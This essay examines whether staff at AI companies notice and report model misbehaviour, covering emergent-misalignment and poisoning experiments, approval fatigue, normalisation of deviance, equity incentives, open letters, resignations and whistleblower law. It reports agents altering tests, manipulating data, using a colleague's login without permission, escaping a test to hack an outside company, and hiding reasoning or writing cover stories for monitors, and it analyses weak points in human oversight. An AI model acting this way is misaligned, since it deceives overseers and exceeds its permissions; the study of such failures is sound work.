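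The effect was much stronger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of training data instead of using them one after the other. With insecure code as 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions in the coding format and less than 0.4% in ordinary chat. These experiments were small and artificial, and they tested answers to questions, not agent work. But they make Anthropic's result easier to understand, since safety training that consists of chats can teach a model to behave in chats while leaving its conduct elsewhere largely unchanged.

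A developer with a hundred million satisfied chat users may still know little about how its model behaves with access to a company's files. Staff who run agents all day are better placed to find out. Many consumers now use agents too, so this gap in knowledge comes from chat use more than from consumer use in general.

Working with agents isn't always enough to reveal misbehaviour either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave models two almost identical jobs, in which they checked whether experimental data met statistical thresholds and reported the result. When the report was for a journal submission, the models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs, often by manipulating the data so that it passed. When it was for a research grant renewal, they misbehaved in 4.5%, so a laboratory that used the agent only for grant applications would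 have concluded that it was honest.

### The two settings side by side

Some failures are likely to escape both staff and consumers because they depend on a cue that few people would think to try. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers knew to mention fish because they had written the recipes, but a developer whose training data contains a harmful pattern by accident doesn't know which cue to try.

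A slight bias spread over many answers is also hard for users to notice. If a chatbot encourages slightly too many people to leave their jobs, each reply can be reasonable on its own, and no user sees enough of them to detect the bias. Cheng and colleagues point out that even developers have difficulty judging from a single personal question whether an answer is sycophantic, because such questions have no agreed right answer. They found the excess sycophancy by comparing thousands of answers with human judgements.

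Only the GPT-4o case supplies a measured time from release to discovery. The other times in the table are rough estimates.

| Failure | Where it arises | Who can see it | How soon | Would staff use reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes files or breaks a program | Coding | The user | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Agent passes a check by altering it | Coding | Anyone who reads the change closely | At review, or months later | Sometimes |
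| Agent manipulates research data | Research | Someone who repeats the analysis from the raw data | Weeks, or never | Seldom |
| Agent goes beyond its permission | Work with agents | The owner of the affected system, or a reader of the logs | Hours, or never | Often, if it disrupts a colleague |
| Chatbot wrongly refuses a request | Consumer chat | The user | At once | Not if staff work without the public filters |
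| Blatant flattery | Consumer chat | Users who test the model or compare notes | Days | Yes, if staff talk to it as consumers do |
| Mild flattery in personal advice | Consumer chat | Researchers who compare many answers with human judgements | Months | Unlikely |
| Confident but bad advice | Consumer chat | A professional, or the user once it fails | Days to years | Only on subjects that staff know |
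| Emotional dependence | Consumer chat | Relatives, friends, clinicians | Weeks to months | Very unlikely |
| Encouragement of delusions | Consumer chat | Relatives, clinicians, journalists, courts | Weeks to months | Very unlikely |
| Misbehaviour that needs an unusual cue | Either | A tester who happens to try the cue | Possibly never | Only by luck |
| Slight bias spread over many answers | Either | Researchers with statistics on many conversations | Months, or never | No |

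## Growing used to odd behaviour

An engineer who sees an agent do something strange for the fiftieth time may not react as they did the first time. A fault that staff would report in a model's first week can therefore go unreported six months later, even if the model hasn't changed.

Three processes can lead staff to grow used to odd behaviour. Suppose an agent ends each job with a note that it skipped one test. Habituation means people react less to something odd because it has happened often without visible harm, so the engineer stops noticing the note. Automation complacency means people check a system less because it is usually right, so the engineer stops opening the agent's report. Normalisation of deviance means a group comes to accept what it once didn't, so the engineer reads the note, remembers that the team looked into skipped tests in the spring, and moves on.

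In the reporting formula, complacency lowers visibility, v, because the user stops looking. Habituation lowers recognition, r, one person at a time. Normalisation lowers r for a whole team at once, so it is a likely source of shared blind spots.

### Habituation to warnings

Most of the evidence relevant to staff comes from computer security warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. That finding alone proves little, because people don't need to reread a message they have already read.

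*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 22 people in a brain scanner saw 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots, six times each and in random order. Activity in regions that handle vision and attention fell steadily over the six showings. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but the response to warnings faded about as fast. Activity rose in regions associated with mind wandering. The participants still pressed a key on 96% of trials, as instructed, so they seemed attentive. They were young people from one university and had no real decision to make, so the experiment shows that their attention faded but not that they made worse choices.

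According to *When information security depends on font size*, people may also be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles ones they have seen. Staff usually use a new model through the same coding tool as the last one, with messages in the same format, so they may give its first odd message no more attention than they gave the old model's hundredth.

### Automation complacency

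Complacency tends to reinforce itself. A new user checks every step, finds nothing wrong and notices how long the checking took. The user then checks less and so finds fewer faults, which makes the agent seem even more reliable.

Psychologists demonstrated the effect in flight simulators in the early 1990s. People doing several tasks at once missed more of an automatic monitor's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. People who only had to watch the monitor caught its failures well. An engineer who supervises several agents while writing a paper is more like the people doing several tasks.

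Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment with coding agents. By default, Claude Code had asked users to approve each action, and the company wanted to know whether an automated check would do better. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89%, regardless of session length.

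Repetition within a session explains only part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most either weren't reading the prompts or didn't see the danger. Some may have brought the habit from their usual work, and others may have cared little about code that wasn't theirs. The drop later in the session could also come from tiredness. Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its own product, but the comparison is hard to dismiss. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so human approval would have added very little protection.

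### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of a booster rocket, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had already seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and Vaughan wanted to know why NASA had kept launching.

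Vaughan describes the sequence in Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*. The first time engineers found damage to an O-ring seal, they accepted it, ran tests and thought they understood the cause. The next launch went well, but the damage came back a few launches later. Because a second O-ring had stopped the hot gas each time, NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of halting flights to redesign the joint. Engineers also added a heat-resistant putty, and the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In a passage from *The Normalization of Deviance* quoted by the University of Chicago Press, Vaughan writes that each departure from predictions "was redefined as an acceptable risk".

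People can grow used to odd behaviour without being careless. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that people inside an organisation can come to see as normal what outsiders see as plainly deviant. *System Effects*, which compares the Challenger accident with the later loss of the shuttle Columbia, adds that NASA treated the shuttle as a finished vehicle although it was still experimental. Every mission had anomalies on many parts, so the damaged O-rings before Challenger and the falling foam before Columbia did not look like signs of danger.

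Frontier models are also experimental, and their developers' staff use them every day and constantly see faults. Suppose an engineer finds that an agent has written a password into a log file. A colleague traces this to an unclear instruction, the team adds a line to the agent's standing instructions, and the problem becomes rarer. When the next model does it slightly more often, the team already has an explanation and a remedy, so it compares the new rate with the old one and no longer asks whether an agent should do this at all. If each new model did it 20% more often than the last, no single increase would look alarming, but after five increases the rate would be about two and a half times the original.

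Correcting odd behaviour with an instruction may also hide the problem. Telling a model not to write passwords in log files can stop it from doing so there while leaving it just as likely to write them somewhere else. The team then gets fewer reports and may wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

### How trust grows among staff

The staff Anthropic interviewed in 2025 described gradually giving Claude harder work. One engineer compared this with learning to rely on Google Maps, first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes with an unfamiliar last mile, and finally for the daily commute. If the app suggests another way, the engineer takes it and trusts "that it considered all options". The engineer said they now used Claude Code similarly.

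Such trust is reasonable because drivers soon notice a badly wrong route, but it can fail because they don't learn whether another road would have been ten minutes faster. An engineer likewise finds out whether the program runs, but not whether the agent used a method the engineer would have rejected.

Staff had good grounds for some of this trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded, so any cheating it missed would count as success.

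Trust may not follow ability closely, though. The same study looked at turns among all Claude Code users, where a turn is the time from when Claude starts work until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. If so, some users were giving the same model more freedom simply because they had used it longer.

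### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic also compared new and experienced Claude Code users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A newcomer who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, though its own caveats weaken this reading somewhat. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and newcomers may have approved actions manually only because that was the default.

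The two kinds of supervision also catch different things. Users approve an action before it happens but usually interrupt after it, which may be too late to stop a deletion. They can also interrupt only when they notice something. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons was that Claude had cheated or exceeded its authority, although some of the corrections may have concerned such cases. A rising interruption rate is therefore good evidence that experienced users still steer the agent, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a hidden shortcut, especially since they left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

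People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. In software that connects directly to Anthropic's models, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic put the approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code at 97% in August 2026, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. The difference suggests that people use judgement on requests that merit it and approve small ones with little thought.

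For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their habits. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. People tend to overstate their own care, so the respondents were probably less careful than these figures suggest.

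Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

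Setting rules in advance doesn't solve this either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. Salerno and colleagues report that rules users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than having users decide on each action or leaving the decisions to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

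Anthropic's own staff now use the automated check by default. It saves them from hundreds of prompts and probably prevents more harm, but it also changes what they can report. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way by itself or asks the user. If Claude finds another way by itself, the blocked attempt may be recorded only in the logs, and the engineer has no reason to remember it.

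### Losing the skill to check

Staff may also become worse at recognising faults because they practise less. Anthropic's 2025 study describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skill to supervise Claude but may lose that skill by using it. One engineer used to learn how a system worked by reading documents and code that turned out to be irrelevant to the problem. Claude now goes straight to the fault, so the engineer no longer builds that understanding. Another worried less about losing the skill itself than about being able to use AI safely without it.

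Others were unconcerned. One said the lost skills would come back if ever needed, and another said AI had sped up their learning. Some worked without Claude now and then to stay in practice. These are self-reports, and people can badly misjudge how AI affects them. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, though the developers thought they were faster.

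They also cite Balepur and colleagues, who found that students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. That is closer to the danger for staff than forgetting how to program, since an engineer who still writes excellent code may not understand a system an agent has built. But results from students may not carry over to engineers with ten years' experience.

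Staff may also be losing the check that comes from asking each other questions. One employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude instead of colleagues. If newcomers ask the model why it did something strange, it explains its own behaviour, and no colleague hears the question.

### Numbness or justified calm

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had got round its restrictions during internal use, Mowshowitz wrote: "We have become numb to all this." In his view, people in the field now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned deployment. He compared patching each incident without fixing the cause to sitting on a time bomb.

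This is opinion, based largely on the tone of OpenAI's report. Mowshowitz also praised the company for taking the model offline and publishing the details. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the same post saw the pause as a good sign because the company had withdrawn a well-loved system even though this hampered its own work. A company completely numb to such incidents would not have done this. But OpenAI could take incidents seriously and still come to see attempted escapes as normal, which is closer to Mowshowitz's actual complaint.

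People who know a model well are also best placed to notice when it changes. Their expectations let them recognise an unexpected request, and ignoring familiar, harmless quirks leaves them more attention for new ones. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off about the flattering GPT-4o update before the public did. At NASA, engineers also warned about the cold before Challenger's last flight, though Columbia Magazine notes that they lacked the data to persuade managers.

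Many oddities are no cause for alarm, such as an agent editing a test that was wrong. Staff who reported every quirk would make the serious ones harder to spot. Experience helps less with a fault that a model has had from the start, because long-time users have nothing to compare it with. A newcomer or an outsider may find it strange at once.

A developer can't use approval rates to distinguish users who catch dangerous requests from users who approve them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users each refuse 3% of the harmless ones. If one user refuses every dangerous request and the other approves them all, their approval rates are 96.9% and 97.0%. To tell them apart, the developer needs cases where it already knows the right answer, or a comparison with people who haven't had time to get used to the model.

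| Evidence | If the calm is justified | If staff have grown used to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that the developer plants in ordinary work | Experienced staff catch at least as many as newcomers | Staff catch fewer the longer they have used the model |
| Newcomers and experienced staff read the same logs | Experienced staff can explain why a worry is unfounded | Experienced staff reply that the model always does that |
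| Staff judge old and new incidents by one written standard | Their judgements match those from the time | They now accept what they once reported |
| The team's explanation of an oddity | It predicts when the oddity will recur | The team revises it after each new case |

A team could also write down in advance how often it will tolerate a fault before it stops using the model. NASA had requirements for its O-rings and waived them, so such a limit works only if the people who want to keep using the model cannot raise it themselves.

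## Incentives to report and incentives to stay quiet

An employee who notices a fault, and hasn't grown used to it, still has to decide whether to tell anyone. That decision, t in the reporting formula, depends on what the employee expects to gain or lose and on what they would be asking for. Telling the training team about a fault usually takes a few minutes. Arguing that the company should stop using a model, or postpone the next one, can mean losing money, goodwill and a tool the employee relies on.

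### Reporting a fault and arguing for a pause

Suppose an engineer notices that an agent has twice used a colleague's login to open files it had no permission to read. Filing a report with the logs attached is ordinary work at a software company, and a clear report may earn thanks because it helps the training team. The engineer could also argue that nobody should use the model until someone understands why it does this. That pause would take agents away from several hundred colleagues in the middle of their projects, and they would ask whether two cases justify it.

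| What is at stake | Reporting a fault | Arguing for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the employee's shares | Little effect, or a gain if the report prevents an incident | A delay may lower it for everyone |
| Deadlines | Minutes, or a few hours to reproduce the fault | Many teams fall behind |
| Standing with colleagues | Often improves | May suffer, especially if the worry proves unfounded |
| Use of the model | Usually continues | Stops |
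| Belief in the company's mission | A reason to report | A reason for or against, depending on how much good the employee thinks the company does by leading |
| Fear that a rival will win | Hardly matters | Often the main objection |

Staff may report small faults more freely than large ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after incidents in 2026, so their staff know that reporting that an agent escaped its restrictions may lead to a pause, whether or not they ask for one. Reporting that the agent writes untidy comments carries no such risk. But a large fault is harder to hide, and an employee who kept quiet about it would face more blame later.

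Research in other workplaces suggests that concern for reputation is a major reason employees stay quiet. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), by Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, reports interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would think badly of them, and some thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample is small, and the 85% figure doesn't show that employees usually keep quiet, since a single instance was enough to count. But in April 2025, OpenAI gave some of its staff reason to doubt that speaking up helps, by releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users despite their unease about it.

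Deadlines add to the pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that people under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process" (Mills, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He feared this would happen in the future, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

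### What staff own

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and the shares closed the first day at $97.17, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. At the listing price, the company's roughly 5,300 employees held stock options and share awards worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each.

The average is misleading because early employees own far more than recent ones. It also leaves out what staff must pay to turn their options into shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) gives that price as only $2.91 a share, so deducting it would lower the average by about $1 million. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 96% of the staff held equity worth more than $1 million and about 600 people held more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra arrived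 at a much lower figure, about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million, partly because it counted only vested equity, which employees have already earned. Both estimates come from models, since the company's filing doesn't list individual holdings.

Much of the wealth depends on staying, because anyone who resigned or lost their job would normally forfeit whatever they had not yet earned. On 30 September, staff had paper gains of $119 billion on their options, of which $73 billion had vested. Anthropic had also set aside about 1.03 billion shares, worth about $85 billion at $83 each, as awards that staff had not yet earned by the day of the listing.

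Staff also can't sell all their shares at once. Non-founders could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first results, and many must then arrange further sales in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). These rules reduce the risk of insider trading, but they also mean that an employee who learns of a serious fault can't quickly sell all their shares and is still exposed to any effect the fault has on the price.

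Anthropic's staff had opportunities to sell shares before the listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback in which people with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million per person. The buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion, about a twenty-fourth of its value at listing. The share price rose by less than that because the company issued new shares in between.

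Much less is publicly known about OpenAI's staff. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. Some people have a stake in both companies. Coxon, for example, had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and still held OpenAI equity when he resigned.

### How equity affects the decision

Suppose an engineer holds $10 million in shares, and delaying the next model by two months would lower the company's value by 2%. The delay would cost the engineer $200,000. But one engineer seldom decides whether a model is delayed. If speaking up makes the delay one percentage point more likely, the engineer's expected loss is only $2,000, which would hardly stop someone with $10 million from speaking up.

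Shared ownership probably matters more. At the listing price, the same 2% would cost Anthropic's staff a total of about $4.6 billion, so nearly everyone the engineer has to persuade would have a reason to hope that the worry is unfounded. This can influence the decision without anyone threatening the engineer or even thinking about money, if colleagues ask harder questions about evidence for a delay than about evidence against it.

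Equity can also encourage staff to report faults, because a public incident can lower the share price and shareholders benefit when someone catches the fault early. This motive is strongest for faults that customers, regulators or journalists would discover, and weakest for those that outsiders will never see, such as an unreleased model's tendency to alter tests.

The closest research is on accounting fraud. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that US companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting their finances, and that those that granted more were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. The finding is a correlation, and it is more relevant to employees who consider going to the authorities than to those who consider filing a bug report, because exposing a fraud almost certainly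 damages the company, whereas an internal report about a model may improve its product.

Even employees who don't want the money for themselves have a reason to care about the share price. Anthropic staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three times as much, so a pledge of $1 million gives charities $4 million. An employee who plans to fund malaria research this way may mind a fall in the share price as much as one who plans to buy a house.

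Employees who have already sold several million dollars' worth of shares may find it easier to speak up, because they risk less by annoying a manager or resigning. Newcomers are the most likely to find a model's habits strange, but they have less freedom to say so because they own the least and have the most left to earn. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its current staff have joined since then. Employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Coxon.

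On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would pace its training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also said staff would need to spend more of their effort checking that the systems are safe. The promise commits the company's leaders and may make it easier for an employee to argue for a delay, but it doesn't change what the delay would cost colleagues who hold shares.

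### Fear that a rival will win

Staff have reasons besides money to oppose a pause, and for many, money may not be the main one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would both be better off if both slowed down, but who each do better by racing, whatever the other does. An employee who accepts this will think that a pause by one company only passes the lead to another, perhaps a less careful one, and so may argue against a pause on safety grounds even while very worried about the risks.

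In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon said researchers at the companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He accepted that competition is real, but told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pushing ahead.

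People can also easily apply the argument to cases it doesn't cover. A rival six months behind doesn't take the lead during a two-week pause, and the argument is never a reason to leave a fault unreported. But an engineer who has accepted for a year that speed protects the world may feel that an afternoon spent documenting an agent's odd behaviour is time lost in the race.

### The open letter of July 2026

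The best evidence that staff sometimes speak up is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of AI companies. More than 1,100 people at nearly a dozen firms had signed it when it appeared on 28 July, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

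The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It says competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace the development of automated AI.

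The open letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this wording let people sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Signing also carried little risk at Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan from Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies then publicly supported the letter. Gold (2026) quotes OpenAI in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* as hoping to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic as "glad to see broad agreement". Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

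The letter also avoided the problem of the rival by proposing tools that would apply to every company. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter helps create common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Someone who worries privately may assume that colleagues aren't worried, and a public list of names corrects that.

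Even under these favourable conditions, most staff didn't sign the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signatures at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind by the evening of the launch. Those are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's employees on LinkedIn. The percentages are rough, and people who didn't sign may have been busy, unaware of the letter, opposed to it or unwilling to sign anything. Anthropic's rate was about three times OpenAI's, which could reflect more concern at Anthropic or a more active campaign there.

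Signing the letter did not require anyone to admit that something was wrong with a particular model. The letter shows that many staff will state a general worry when their managers share it and the remedy applies equally to all companies. It is very little evidence of whether they would report a specific incident, such as an agent using a colleague's login.

### Resignations in 2026

Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. His remaining OpenAI shares may still give him a financial interest in the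 industry, but that would discourage such a warning.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An employee with his seniority could evidently say this in public and keep his job, at least at the time.

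David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about a month later, after three and a half years. He had helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Financial Express' *'Not nearly careful enough'*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he criticised releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, and argued that AI needs precautions like those common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

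According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026), Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. He worked in safety and was one of the longest-serving employees, so a recently hired engineer would have even less influence.

Both men objected more to the pace and culture of the work than to particular, previously unknown faults. But a general warning can include an observation that staff have stopped treating as news. Coxon, for example, told Mills that models now recognise when people are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

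### What unnamed employees told Axios

Mills's Axios report of 24 November draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources who knew about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The debates covered whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

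The sources also said that the most advanced models bypass safety restrictions when cheating raises their score, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff who knew firsthand what a release could mean feared that executives would put profit before safety, and employees at more than one company felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

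OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safy", that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. The spokesperson cited the delayed pretraining of a recent model as an example. In these replies, neither company denied the fears or addressed the complaint about executives.

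The report appeared five days after Anthropic's listing, when the company's staff had more to lose from bad news than before. Some of them may have spoken to Mills anyway, but she doesn't say how many of her sources worked at each company or when she interviewed them, and some worked at neither. Readers also can't tell which of the sources' claims came from what they saw themselves and which came from colleagues.

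### Who speaks, and about what

This evidence rules out the idea that staff keep quiet about danger, but it helps much less in estimating t. An employee can sign a letter about losing control of AI and, the same day, accept an agent's unexplained change to a test without feeling any contradiction. No developer seems to have published how many faults its staff report, or how many they notice and leave unreported.

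At Anthropic, a general warning about AI even agrees with the company's official position. Its listing prospectus names "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. By contrast, an employee who says that the agents behind next week's launch have been altering tests is questioning the work of close colleagues.

The Axios report shows that staff notice some misbehaviour and talk about it. But hidden reasoning and cheating for reward are dramatic faults that safety researchers deliberately look for. The report can't show whether staff also speak up about less dramatic ones, such as small errors in data or advice that is slightly too agreeable. Interviewing more staff also wouldn't reveal a fault that they all tend to miss.

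People who speak in public aren't a random sample either. Even if all of Axios' sources were employees, they would be fewer than two in every thousand of the two companies' staff. Safety researchers are prominent among those who speak, and they are probably more worried than the average engineer, since worry may be why they chose the work. Senior and long-serving staff can speak frankly at less risk, which tends to hide the views of newcomers. Public statements can also understate private concern. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express fear in private. This is one person's account, but it means that a count of public warnings could either overstate or understate concern among staff.

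### Confidentiality and whistleblower rules

Contracts limit what staff can say outside the company. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A month earlier, Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from the promise.

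Companies also have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses and the details of their models, and it can be hard to distinguish a warning from a leak. In October, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentioned reports, attributed to the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Those reports don't show that the researchers were whistleblowers, and there was no reported connection between their dismissals and Robinson's departure. Even so, colleagues who hear of such a dismissal may become more cautious about what they write down or pass on.

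California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects some staff who report concerns. As Kwon and Casper explain, it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must update them monthly on the investigation. The law forbids retaliation against covered employees who take concerns to a manager with authority over them, a colleague with the power to investigate, California's attorney general or a federal authority.

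It protects warnings about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's general whistleblower law also covers other employees, but only if they report something they reasonably believe breaks the law. Neither law protects someone for talking to a journalist about a model that only worries them, which helps explain why Axios' sources stayed anonymous.

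Most of the faults in the earlier examples fall outside these rules.

| What an employee reports | Does SB 53's whistleblower protection apply? |
|---|---|
| A safety evaluator warns a regulator that an unreleased model evades oversight in a way that could cause a catastrophe | Yes |
| A safety evaluator warns that the company has broken its duties under the law | Yes |
| A product engineer outside safety work gives the same warning | Probably not, though the general law may help if there is a breach |
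| An engineer reports that an agent alters tests | No, unless the consequences could be catastrophic |
| An employee reports that a chatbot makes lonely users dependent | Probably not |

Engineers who report altered tests inside the company rarely need legal protection, since such reports are normal work. The law is more useful to someone who has reported a serious danger, got no answer and wants to report it outside the company.

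SB 53 goes further than many AI rules in covering models that never leave the company. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and say whether internal use was involved. The law also requires a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside, but it doesn't define the word. Anthropic's use of Model 2 would seem to qualify on any ordinary reading, but a one-month trial by a single research team might not.

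State officials receive summaries without the underlying test results, and the law gives them no independent way to verify companies' claims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties for internal use and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But Kwon and Casper found no equivalent whistleblower protection in it.

Officials depend on staff most when a model has no outside users, because only an employee is likely to know if the company's summary leaves out a problem. Kwon and Casper point out that this employee must recognise the problem, understand that it matters legally and accept a risk to their career despite legal protection.

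## What staff use caught and missed in 2026

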